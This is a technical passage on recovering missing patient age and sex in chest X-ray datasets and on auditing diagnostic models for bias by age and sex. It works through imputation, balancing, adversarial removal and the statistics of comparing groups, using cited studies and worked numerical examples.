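Radiologists often begin a report with a phrase such as "64-year-old woman with cough", and a simple program can extract the age and sex from it. This is worth trying for IU X-ray, which has reports but no age or sex fields.

De-identification limits how much age and sex information can be recovered from report text. In MIMIC-CXR, the team deleted the part of each report that contained patient information and replaced other identifying details with three underscores. A description of the patient may remain as "___-year-old woman", which gives the sex but not the age. The team also blacked out the dates of birth that sometimes appear in X-ray images.

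A text search can mistake "20-year smoking history" for an age, or take "mother had breast cancer" as a description of the patient. Developers can measure the error rate by running the search on reports from patients whose age and sex they already know. They should also check whether it finds an age more often in reports on sick patients, since radiologists may describe a patient in more detail when something is wrong.

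### Estimating age and sex from the image

Models can recognise age and sex in an X-ray, so they can estimate missing values. As Ridley reported in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*, Jason Adleberg and colleagues trained separate models for sex and age group on 55,174 PA views from MIMIC-CXR. They tested the models on CheXpert and on a small set from hospitals in New York.

*Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* (2021) instead estimated age in years, using 66,643 chest X-rays of 47,060 healthy adults with an average age of 39.

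Wasserthal, Cyriac and colleagues (2026), in *Extending TotalSegmentator*, trained models to recover missing details from CT and MR scans of many parts of the body. They used 57,291 CT and 43,200 MR examinations from a hospital in Basel, and also tested the CT model on 54 scans from an outside collection.

| Study | Test images | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adleberg and colleagues | Chest X-rays, CheXpert | AUROC 0.854 (age groups) | AUROC 0.994 |
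| Adleberg and colleagues | Chest X-rays, New York | AUROC 0.892 (age groups) | AUROC 0.997 |
| *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* | Chest X-rays, healthy adults | Average error 2.1 years | AUROC above 0.99 |
| Wasserthal and colleagues | CT, same hospital | Average error 4.4 years | F1 0.990 |
| Wasserthal and colleagues | MR, same hospital | Average error 7.1 years | F1 0.970 |
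| Wasserthal and colleagues | CT of the chest only, outside collection | Average error 5.9 years | F1 0.941 |

Sex is easier to recover than age. The average error of 2.1 years in estimated age is small, but it comes from healthy and fairly young people, so the error may be much larger in hospital patients.

An AUROC does not directly show how many patients a model would put in the wrong group. If the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUROC of 0.994 misclassifies about 4% of patients at the best threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.854 misclassifies about 23%. Adleberg's age model probably sorted patients into more than two groups, so the 23% figure is only a guide.

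Errors in estimated age also matter most near the edge of an age band. Estimates with an average error of 5.9 years would put a 57-year-old in the group aged 60 and over about a third of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

#### Errors differ between groups

A model with good average accuracy can still make many errors in some groups. On ChestX-ray14, *Gender and age detection assist convolutional neural networks* reports an accuracy for predicting sex of 0.96 for men and 0.94 for women. For predicting age group, the accuracy was 0.95 for children up to 10, 0.87 for ages 11 to 20, 0.88 for ages 21 to 30, and 0.92 for ages 31 to 120. The last group is so wide that the model is of little use for filling in ages in an adult collection.

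Training data partly explain such differences. Wasserthal and colleagues trained their model on patients aged 12 and over, few of them under 18, and warn that it may not work for younger patients. Children probably need a separate model. *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed with 128,008 images from two Shanghai hospitals.

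Adleberg and colleagues trained their models only on PA views, so the models may make more mistakes on AP views taken at the bedside.

### When disease makes a chest look older

An estimated age reflects how old the chest looks, and disease can change that. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, the heart and the aortic arch were among the regions that most influenced the age estimate. Both can look abnormal in a young person with heart disease.

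Some researchers use this effect deliberately to measure health. Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Based Estimated Pulmonary Biological Age From Chest Computed Tomography Images*, developed a measure of how old a person's lungs appear. *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality* (2026) applied the CXR-Age model to the X-rays of patients about to have a heart procedure. The estimated age helped predict who would die afterwards, even when combined with a standard surgical risk score.

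CXR-Age is an extreme case because its developers first trained it to predict actual age and then retrained it to predict death. The result doesn't show how strongly disease affects the age estimates of a model trained only on actual age. A developer can measure that effect by comparing the model's errors on sick and healthy patients whose ages are known.

Even a moderate effect can create a false link between age and disease. Suppose a collection has 1,000 patients aged 50 to 59 and 1,000 aged 60 to 69, spread evenly over the years, and 10% of each group has a disease. A model estimates the ages of healthy patients perfectly but adds five years to everyone with the disease. Half of the 100 diseased patients in their fifties then move into the older group:

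| | True age: patients | True age: diseased | Estimated age: patients | Estimated age: diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 950 | 50 (5.3%) |
| 60 and over | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,050 | 150 (14.3%) |

The disease now seems almost three times as common in the older group, although age makes no difference to it.

Estimated ages can also hide the shortcut an auditor is looking for. Suppose a diagnostic model raises its score whenever a chest looks old. It will give false alarms for healthy 45-year-olds with unusually old-looking chests, but an age model is likely to estimate that these patients are over 60. The auditor then counts their false alarms in the older group, so the diagnostic model looks safer for younger patients than it is.

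### How wrong values hide a gap

Even purely random errors distort a comparison, because they mix the groups. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of men and women with a disease, and a sex classifier mislabels a share e of each at random. Of the patients labelled as women, a share 1 − e really are women and a share e are men. If the diagnostic model has a sensitivity of s_W in women and s_M in men, the auditor will observe

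labelled women: (1 − e) × s_W + e × s_M

labelled men: (1 − e) × s_M + e × s_W

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If a model's sensitivity is 90% in women and 80% in men, and 15% of the recovered sex labels in each group are wrong, the observed sensitivities are 88.5% and 81.5%. The measured gap is then 7 points, while the true gap is 10.

| Share with the wrong sex | Observed gap when the true gap is 10 points |
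|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 |
| 4% | 9.2 |
| 15% | 7.0 |
| 23% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 0 |

An error rate of 4%, roughly what the best sex classifiers achieve under the bell-curve assumption, does little harm here, but an error rate of 23% removes almost half of the gap.

Labelling errors distort results more when one group is small. If women make up 10% of the patients and the classifier mislabels 5% of each sex, about a third of the patients labelled as women are men. A true 10-point gap between the sexes would then be measured as 6.7 points, compared with 9 if the groups were equal in size. The same happens with any small group, such as patients over 80 in a dataset of mostly younger people.

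If the error rate e is known, an auditor can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2e. This widens the margin of error by the same factor, so with an error rate of 15%, a margin of 3 points becomes 4.3. The error rate must come from similar patients, since a rate measured on healthy adults may be too low for a hospital ward.

The correction fails if the errors are not random. Suppose a model detects disease in 85 of 100 women and 85 of 100 men who have it. The sex classifier labels 10 of the women as men, and the model missed the disease in all 10, perhaps because their images were blurred. The model now seems to detect disease in 85 of 90 women (94%) and 85 of 110 men (77%), a gap of 17 points that comes entirely from the classifier's errors.

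### Multiple imputation

Imputation means filling in a missing value by using the other information in the collection. The simplest version gives every patient without an age the average age, which piles them all into one age band and treats a guess as a fact. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in each gap several times with different plausible values:

1. Using the patients with a recorded age, fit a statistical model that predicts age from other fields, such as the diagnosis, sex, hospital and view.
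2. For each missing age, draw a random value from the range the model considers plausible. Repeat this to create several complete copies of the data, often 20 or more. The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the statistical model itself.
3. Run the same analysis on every copy.
4. Average the results, and use the differences between copies to widen the margin of error.

The last step follows a formula by the statistician Donald Rubin. If W is the average squared standard error within the copies, B is the variance of the results between them, and m is the number of copies, the total variance is

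T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

Suppose five copies give gaps of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points between younger and older patients, each with a standard error of 2. The average gap is 10, W is 4 and B is 2.5, so T is 4 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7. The standard error is the square root of 7, or about 2.6. An analysis of a single copy would have given 2, which is too small.

The usual form of the method assumes that values are missing at random. In POLCOVID, this would mean that within each hospital and diagnosis, older patients were no more likely than younger ones to have a missing age. An auditor can't confirm this from the data, but can add or subtract ten years from all the imputed ages and see whether the conclusion changes.

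The statistical model must also include every variable that the later analysis compares. If the analysis tests whether a diagnostic model misses disease more often in young patients, the imputation has to use both the diagnosis and the diagnostic model's score. Otherwise the imputed ages will be unrelated to the diagnostic model's mistakes, and the measured gap between age groups will shrink, as it does with random misclassification.

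Imputation works poorly when few values are known or when the patients with known values differ too much from those with missing ones. In VinDr-CXR, it would have to estimate about three-quarters of the ages from the remaining quarter, without knowing which hospital an image came from. In the merged COVID-19 collections, imputing the Guangzhou patients' ages from the Cohen patients would give adult ages to small children.

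The developer can improve the imputation by including an age estimated from the image among the fields in step 1, along with the diagnosis. If the image estimates are five years too high for sick patients, the statistical model can learn this from the patients with known ages and correct for it. The random draws in step 2 allow for the remaining error. This method is safer than using the image estimate directly, but it needs enough patients with known ages, both sick and healthy.

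### Auditing a group or filling in a record

An estimate can be good enough to describe a group and still be wrong for many individuals. If a classifier mislabels 4% of each sex in a dataset of 10,000 images, 30% of them of women, it would estimate that 31.6% show women. That is close enough for most purposes, but 400 images would have the wrong sex, and nobody would know which ones.

Adleberg and colleagues suggested using their models to check that a collection represents different groups and to fill in missing information for large numbers of discharged patients. The first use has much stronger support. Wasserthal and colleagues recommend their estimates for checking metadata and selecting groups of patients for research, but not for replacing verified measurements.

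Checking existing values also requires a person to make the final decision. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images have the wrong recorded sex, and the classifier is wrong 4% of the time. It would flag 96 of the 100 wrong records, but also 396 correct ones, so about one flag in five would be a real error. Some of the correct records it flags may belong to transgender patients. Overwriting every flagged value would increase the number of errors from 100 to 400.

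Age estimates are more useful for finding large discrepancies, such as a recorded age of 4 on an X-ray that looks like a 60-year-old's. They could also help find children among the VinDr-CXR images that have no age, if the model was trained on enough images of children. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier model that could distinguish adults from children on chest X-rays, which is much easier than estimating an exact age.

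A developer who publishes estimates should put them in a separate column and leave the original field empty. Later users can replace the estimates if the hospital finds the real values.

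## Using age and sex when training a model

Once a collection has usable ages and sexes, its developer has four main choices for how to handle them in training.

| Choice | What training requires | If a new patient's age or sex is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Nothing | The score is unaffected, but the hospital can't include the patient in a check by age or sex |
| Give them to the model as inputs | A correct value for nearly every image | The model needs a substitute value, and a bad one can change the result |
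| Balance the training data | A value for every image to be balanced | The score is unaffected, but nobody can adjust it to how common the disease is at the patient's age |
| Train the model to discard them | Values for a large and representative share of the images | The score is unaffected, but nobody can check whether the removal worked for such patients |

### Leaving age and sex out

The simplest choice is to train on images and labels alone, but a model can still pick up age from the images. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained models on ChestX-ray14 to detect pleural effusion, atelectasis or any abnormality, without including the patients' ages in the training data. They then froze each model and trained a small add-on to estimate age from the model's internal numbers. The estimates were off by 11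 to 12 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by 13.6 years, and a model trained specifically to estimate age was off by 6.4. The diagnostic models therefore kept some information about age, though far less than the images contain. Their error rates also varied with the patients' age.

### Giving age and sex to the model

A developer can add the patient's age and sex to z, the list of numbers that the model derives from an image. In the simplest version, the model calculates

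log-odds of disease = b + w · z + c × age + d × sex,

and training sets b, w, c and d. The advantage is that age can count as evidence openly. A doctor can enter a different age and see how much the score changes.

A missing age can make the score badly wrong. Suppose c is 0.03 per year and a 70-year-old's score is 50%. If the hospital's software enters 0 for a missing age, the log-odds fall by 2.1 and the score drops to 11%. If it enters an average age of 50 instead, the score drops to 35%.

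One way to handle missing ages is to add an "unknown" value and hide the ages of a random share of patients during training, so that the model learns to work without them. The hiding has to be random because, if "unknown" appears only where the age was already missing, the model can learn to treat it as a sign of health, which it often is in VinDr-CXR.

Another remedy is to calculate the score for every plausible age and average the results:

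P(disease | image) = Σₐ P(disease | image, age a) × P(age a | image).

For example, if a patient of unknown age has a 40% chance of being under 50, and the model gives a 10% probability of disease for that age group and 30% for patients 50 and over, the weighted average is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. This method needs a second model to estimate age, and errors in that estimate affect the average.

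Giving a model the patient's age doesn't remove signs of age from the image, so the model can still use both. Brown and colleagues warn that a model may stereotype patients by giving too much weight to an attribute such as age and too little to direct evidence of disease. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of models that combine images with other data, adds that biases can compound across inputs.

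### Balancing the numbers of men and women

Balancing a training set by sex can mean including as many women as men, which gives the model enough examples of each sex, or making a disease equally common in both, which stops sex from predicting the label.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested the first kind. They trained models to detect 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. They repeated this with 20 random splits of 48,568 images each and tested every model separately on men and women. Each split had the same number of images of each disease for both sexes, so differences in how common the diseases were can't explain the results.

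Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training set, models performed significantly worse on that sex, on average, than models trained on a balanced set. For each sex, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well as one trained only on that sex. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in the CheXpert dataset.

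The experiment shows that the mix of sexes in training matters, but doesn't explain why some differences remain when the mix is equal. Nina Weng and colleagues investigated this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, the study that cropped the breasts out of the images. A few patients supply a large share of the data, with up to 184 images each in ChestX-ray14 and 89 in CheXpert, so the team used one image per patient, choosing one with the disease where possible. They then trained models on data from 0%, 50% or 100% women.

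For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), models tested on ChestX-ray14 did better on men whatever the training mix, even when trained only on women. Models tested on CheXpert did better on women, a reversal that can't easily be explained by anatomy.

Weng and colleagues then swapped the test sets. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when they tested on ChestX-ray14, regardless of which collection they had trained on. At least part of the cause therefore lies in the ChestX-ray14 test images or their labels, and changing the training data cannot fix that part. The study did not identify the cause.

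Treatment is one possible reason a model may seem better at diagnosing one sex. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for both collections did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and on those with a drain but no pneumothorax. If more of the men's pneumothorax images in a collection show drains, a model that relies on drains will seem better at diagnosing men.

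### Balancing how common the disease is

The second kind of balancing breaks the link between an attribute and the label. Take the earlier invented collection of 1,000 X-rays, in which 5% of patients under 50 and 25% of the others have a disease. The developer can give each image a weight that determines how much it counts in training:

weight = P(age group) × P(label) ÷ P(age group and label together).

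| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, diseased | 25 | 3.00 | 75 |
| Under 50, healthy | 475 | 0.89 | 425 |
| 50 and over, diseased | 125 | 0.60 | 75 |
| 50 and over, healthy | 375 | 1.13 | 425 |

After weighting, 15% of each age group has the disease, so knowing the age group no longer helps to predict the label. But each of the 25 young patients with the disease now counts three times, and so does any mistake in their labels. Dropping images instead would avoid this, but reaching 25% in both groups would mean discarding 400 of the 475 healthy young patients.

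A developer who weights images by age cannot calculate a weight for an image with no recorded age. If the developer adds such images back unweighted, and most of them show healthy young people, youth will again be associated with health in the training data.

Balancing also changes what the scores mean. The weighted data imply that 15% of people have the disease at any age, so the scores are too high for the young and too low for the old if doctors read them as probabilities. A hospital can correct this by multiplying the odds by

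[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [0.15 ÷ 0.85],

where p is the true prevalence at the patient's age. A score of 50% becomes 23% for a patient under 50 and 65% for an older one. This assumes that the disease looks the same at both ages. Without the patient's age, the hospital can't make the correction.

### Training a model to discard age

In adversarial training, the developer attaches two outputs to the same network. One predicts the disease and the other predicts age. The age output trains normally, to estimate age as well as it can. The layers they share train to reduce

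error in predicting disease − λ × error in predicting age.

The minus sign means that training adjusts the shared layers to make age harder to estimate, and λ sets the strength of this effect. This technique, called gradient reversal, flips the direction of the age output's corrections before they reach the shared layers. The developer can remove the age output after training, so the finished model needs only the image.

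Images without a recorded age can still help train a network to predict disease. But if they all come from one clinic, the network isn't trained to remove age information from the features it extracts from that clinic's images, and nobody can measure whether those features still contain it.

### Testing whether a model uses age

Before removing age, a developer should find out whether it causes any harm. G-AUDIT identifies attributes that a model could use. Shortcut testing, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced, looks for evidence that a model's unequal errors depend on one:

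1. Train many versions of the model, each with an added age output. In some, the age output pushes the shared layers to keep more information about age, and in others it pushes them to keep less.
2. Freeze each version and measure how well a simple predictor can estimate age from its internal numbers.
3. Measure how much each version's sensitivity and false positive rate change with age.
4. Check whether versions that retain less information about age also have more equal error rates.

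In step 3, the researchers fitted two curves of the model's predictions against age, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. They averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get s. The odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of about e^(10s) over ten years of age, so an s of 0.01 means a change of roughly 10.5% per decade. For their ordinary models, s was between 0.01 and 0.02.

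The researchers trained 125 versions of an effusion model on ChestX-ray14, using five random starts for each of 25 settings of the age output. They repeated the test on two versions of the dataset with selected images removed. In the table, a negative correlation means that models with less information about age had more equal error rates.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUROC | Correlation |
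|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The original data produced a weak but statistically significant age shortcut, even though patients with effusion were only three years older on average. Widening the age gap made the shortcut much stronger. It also raised the AUROC, because age then helped to predict the label, so a developer comparing the models by AUROC alone would have preferred the most biased one.

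For effusion, balancing the data removed the detectable shortcut with no loss of AUROC. Adversarial training on the biased data only roughly halved the differences by age.

The amount of age information in a model poorly predicted harm across training sets. Among models from which age could be estimated to within about nine years, the odds of a positive prediction changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

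A model's error rates can also differ between groups for reasons other than a shortcut. In a test on skin photographs, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model missed acne more often in older patients. Changing how much age information the model held had no significant effect on this difference. Acne may look different in older people, or the model may have been trained on too few older patients with acne.

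Shortcut testing requires recorded ages, enough patients at each age, and many rounds of training. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how many patients the shortcut affects.

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, propose a test for bias that does not alter the diagnostic model. An image generator makes a copy of an X-ray in which only an attribute such as sex has changed, and a statistical test checks whether the model's predictions change too. On CheXpert, the test flagged 96.3% of strongly biased models but also wrongly flagged 15.3% of the least biased ones. The test depends on the generator changing nothing else, which is hard to guarantee. For example, if the copy also has a smaller heart, a different cardiomegaly score may be correct.

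### Editing age and sex out of the image

A developer can also try to remove signs of a patient's age or sex from an X-ray before the diagnostic model sees it. The 2026 study *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* tested this on ChestX-ray14. The researchers trained an image generator to alter signs of sex or age at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0 the signs stay as they were, at 1 a woman's X-ray should look like a man's, and at 0.5 it should look like neither. They then trained a diagnostic model on the edited images and used a separate classifier to check whether the patient's sex or age was still recognisable.

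| Measure | Original images | Sex edited (0.5) | Age edited (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising sex | 0.997 | 0.83 | – |
| AUROC for recognising age group | 0.94 | – | 0.80 |
| Average AUROC for 15 labels | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.762 |
| AUROC gap between men and women | 0.031 | 0.026 | – |
| AUROC gap between age groups | 0.052 | – | 0.053 |
| AUROC in the worse-off sex | 0.760 | 0.746 | – |
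| AUROC in the worse-off age group | 0.731 | – | 0.698 |

The edit made sex and age harder to recognise but did not hide them, and diagnosis became less accurate. The gap between the sexes narrowed slightly, but the model got worse for the sex for which it was already less accurate. Editing age did not narrow the age gap at all. Balanced sampling did slightly better on age, with a gap of 0.049 and an AUROC of 0.737 in the age group with the worse results.

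Stronger editing doesn't hide the patient's sex. At full strength, the AUROC for recognising sex was 0.016, whereas complete removal would give about 0.5. The classifier was almost always wrong, so reversing its answers would make it almost always right.

A half-strength edit is meant to reach the same midpoint for men and women, so in principle it doesn't require the patient's recorded sex, though an edit of any other strength does.

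These results come from one collection and one training run. The editing method's original developers reported much better results, with a gap of only 0.006 between the sexes. When the 2026 team retrained that earlier design, sex remained almost fully recognisable and diagnosis was no better than chance, so the method seems hard to reproduce.

### What removal can delete

Removing age and sex is meant to keep a model from using them as shortcuts, but it may also remove evidence of disease.

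Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, set out the objection mathematically. If a model's internal numbers contain no information about age, its scores must be distributed the same way in every age group, so it will call the same share, q, of each group positive. In a group where a share p has the disease, at least |q − p| of the calls must be wrong. The error rates of two groups therefore add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them. For cardiomegaly in PadChest, prevalence differs by 12.6 percentage points between patients under 60 and the rest, so the two error rates would total at least that much. A model that made no errors would call a larger share positive in the group with the higher prevalence, so its answers would reveal something about age.

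A milder version of removal hides age only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for differences in prevalence between age groups, but Petersen and colleagues argue that it can still erase differences in severity. If older patients with effusion tend to have more fluid, the model has to treat a large effusion in an old patient like a smaller one in a young patient. It also can't lower its confidence as much as it should for patients whose images are harder to read.

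In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much removal reduces accuracy in practice, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They used six general models to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers for each of ten labels. They then subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, and retrained the classifier.

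Sex was easy to recognise (AUROC 0.942), but removing it lowered the AUROC for the labels by less than 0.001, compared with 0.012 for removing age. This fits the prevalence figures, which vary more with age than with sex. Sharma's earlier experiment removed both attributes together, so most of the loss there may have come from removing age.

Removing age along with signs of heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.026 and did not make them more equal across age and sex groups. The gaps in AUROC between groups stayed the same on average and narrowed in only 58 of 120 comparisons.

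This is evidence against only one simple kind of removal. A more flexible classifier could still recognise sex after the subtraction, with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also looked for changes in AUROC gaps, which can stay the same even when the rates of false alarms and missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold become more equal between groups.

### Whether corrections last at a new hospital

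The best argument for removal comes from tests on data from other hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels and six training methods. Some methods gave more weight to small or badly served groups, and others used adversarial training. They then tested the models on five other datasets. For diseases, they measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of cases missed.

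With ordinary training, the share of cardiomegaly cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several methods nearly closed that gap on MIMIC-CXR while keeping a similar AUROC. For the label "No Finding", however, the reliability of scores as probabilities varied more across the groups in models with more equal error rates.

The fairness corrections often failed to carry over to other datasets. For effusion and age, the models that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR were also the fairest on other datasets, with a correlation of 0.98. But for pneumothorax and combined groups of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

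A gap between the sexes can appear when a model is used on a new dataset. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Developers usually can't see a future hospital's data, so Yang and colleagues tested how to choose a model using only the developers' own data. They considered only models with nearly the best overall AUROC. Choosing the one that encoded the least information about the demographic attribute led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developers' data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of that information gave the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

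Petersen and colleagues had pointed out that a model that hides age in one collection may not hide it in another. The two findings are compatible, because removing an attribute can help on average without being guaranteed to help at a particular hospital. Yang and colleagues themselves advise against removing an attribute that directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. They would have the model rely on that attribute in proportion to its true effect.

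The study excluded patients with a missing age or sex, so its results don't show how the corrections would affect them in a clinic. It also set a new decision threshold for each collection, so a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold may see larger differences than the study found.

Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, told Inside Precision Medicine that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and, if they have enough data, train a model themselves.

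### Choosing for a clinical use

Suppose an emergency department wants software that moves X-rays with a probable pleural effusion to the top of the radiologist's list. Some patients arrive unconscious and without identification, so their age is unknown.

Balancing the training data by age has the strongest support here. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on effusion, it removed the detectable shortcut without lowering the AUROC. This method requires ages only for the training images, so the software can score an unidentified patient like any other. The results of Larrazabal and colleagues suggest that the developer should also include enough men and women.

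A developer can reasonably leave out age and sex without balancing the data if shortcut testing finds no shortcuts and error rates are similar across groups. This may be the only option when few ages are recorded, but the developer then needs another set of images with known ages to check the model.

Adversarial training makes more sense if balancing would discard too many images, or if the developer plans to sell the software to hospitals whose data it can't see. The developer should compare the adversarially trained model with an ordinary one in every group, because a smaller gap between groups is no benefit if it comes from missing more effusions in all of them.

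Knowing the patient's age helps a model little in detecting an effusion, because an effusion is visible in the image. Age would also be missing for some of the sickest patients.

However, if the software estimates a patient's risk of osteoporosis from a routine chest X-ray, the developer should supply age as an input, because age helps predict that risk and a clinic with scheduled appointments almost always knows it. The developer should also train the model to handle cases where age is missing. The chest X-ray experiments by Larrazabal, Brown, Yang and their colleagues all used models that received only images, so the developer would have to measure the benefit by training the same model with and without age.

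## Comparing a model's errors by age and sex

Hryniewska and colleagues trained a detector on VinDr-CXR, the dataset whose metadata they had audited, and measured its precision for 14 findings by age and sex. For an enlarged aorta, precision was 0.13 in patients under 50 and 0.74 in patients aged 50 or over. About seven in eight detections were therefore false in the younger group, compared with about one in four in the older group.

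Differences in prevalence alone could produce this gap. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups:

| Per 1,000 images | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Images with an enlarged aorta | 18 (1.8%) | 260 (26%) |
| Correct alarms | 14 | 208 |
| False alarms | 98 | 74 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.74 |

These prevalences are plausible, since 15.65% of all the training images have the label. But the precision figures don't prove equal skill either. A prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 79% would also give a precision of 0.13.

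The labels also make the comparison less certain. The researchers counted a detection as correct if any radiologist had marked the finding anywhere in the image, and the radiologists may have been inconsistent about marking an enlarged aorta in older patients. Precision still matters to a doctor who has to act on the model's detections, but comparing the model's skill fairly across groups requires its sensitivity and false positive rate in each one.

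### A procedure for the comparison

1. Choose the age bands, findings and comparisons before looking at the results.
2. Keep patients of unknown age or sex as separate groups.
3. Set the decision threshold on validation images, which are separate from both the training and test images, and don't change it during the test.
4. Report the AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate for each group, along with the number of patients and the number of images with and without the finding.
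5. Calculate margins of error by resampling patients, not images.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

The first step prevents the common mistake of looking through dozens of groups and then testing only the one with the worst result. An analyst who does this is likely to mistake chance for a real difference. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against this practice in *meval*, a free toolbox for such comparisons.

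An analyst also has to decide what to compare each group with. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone else in the test set. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it, so they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. A difference between those two groups could come from age, sex or both.

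Accuracy and F1, like precision, depend on prevalence. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer model, its accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its AUROC did not. The accuracy differences apparently arose because cancer was more common in some groups.

#### Patients of unknown age

Leaving out patients of unknown age can change the result. In an invented test set, 400 images show a disease:

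| Age group | Images with the disease | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 60 and over | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Unknown | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Among patients with a recorded age, sensitivity is 5 points lower for those under 60 than for those 60 or over. If all the patients of unknown age were under 60, the younger group's sensitivity would fall to 70% and the gap would grow to 15 points. If they were all 60 or over, the older group's sensitivity would fall to 77%, slightly below the younger group's.

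The model misses far more disease in patients whose age is unknown. A report that covered only patients with recorded ages would leave this out.

#### Many comparisons

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

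Both methods limit the chance of even one false discovery. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, which suits a study of hundreds of models.

### How many patients a group needs

A model's sensitivity in a group is uncertain when few patients in that group have the disease. If it detects 34 of 40 cases, its sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. If it detects 340 of 400, the interval narrows to about 81% to 88%. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula in small samples. They assume one image per patient.

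Comparing two groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 80%, a study needs about 200 patients with the disease in each group, or about 800 if the gap is half that size. If only 2% of young patients have the disease, finding 200 cases means collecting X-rays from 10,000 of them.

The difference between the best and worst groups is especially misleading because chance alone almost always produces one. If a model's true sensitivity were 85% in each of four groups of 100 diseased patients, the best and worst results would still differ by about 7 percentage points on average. Adding more age bands makes this chance difference larger.

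#### Why to resample patients

Several X-rays of one patient tend to produce similar errors, so 400 images from 100 patients carry less information than 400 images from 400 patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) allow for this by drawing patients at random, with all their images, until the sample has as many patients as the original test set. The same patient can be drawn more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the results vary by chance.

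To test whether groups differ, they first calculate the observed difference, where m_j is the result in group j:

D = largest m_j − smallest m_j.

For each resample b, they subtract each group's original result before taking the difference:

D_b = largest (m_jb − m_j) − smallest (m_jb − m_j).

The subtraction removes any real difference between the groups, so the values of D_b show how far apart equally well-served groups would be by chance. The p-value is

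p = (1 + number of resamples with D_b ≥ D) ÷ (1 + number of resamples).

Lotfinia and colleagues checked the method by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A correct test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. When they compared the groups' false positive rates, resampling patients gave a p-value below 0.05 in 5.2% of tests, while treating every image as independent gave one in 52%.

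### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and all the scores in group B are half a unit higher than in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
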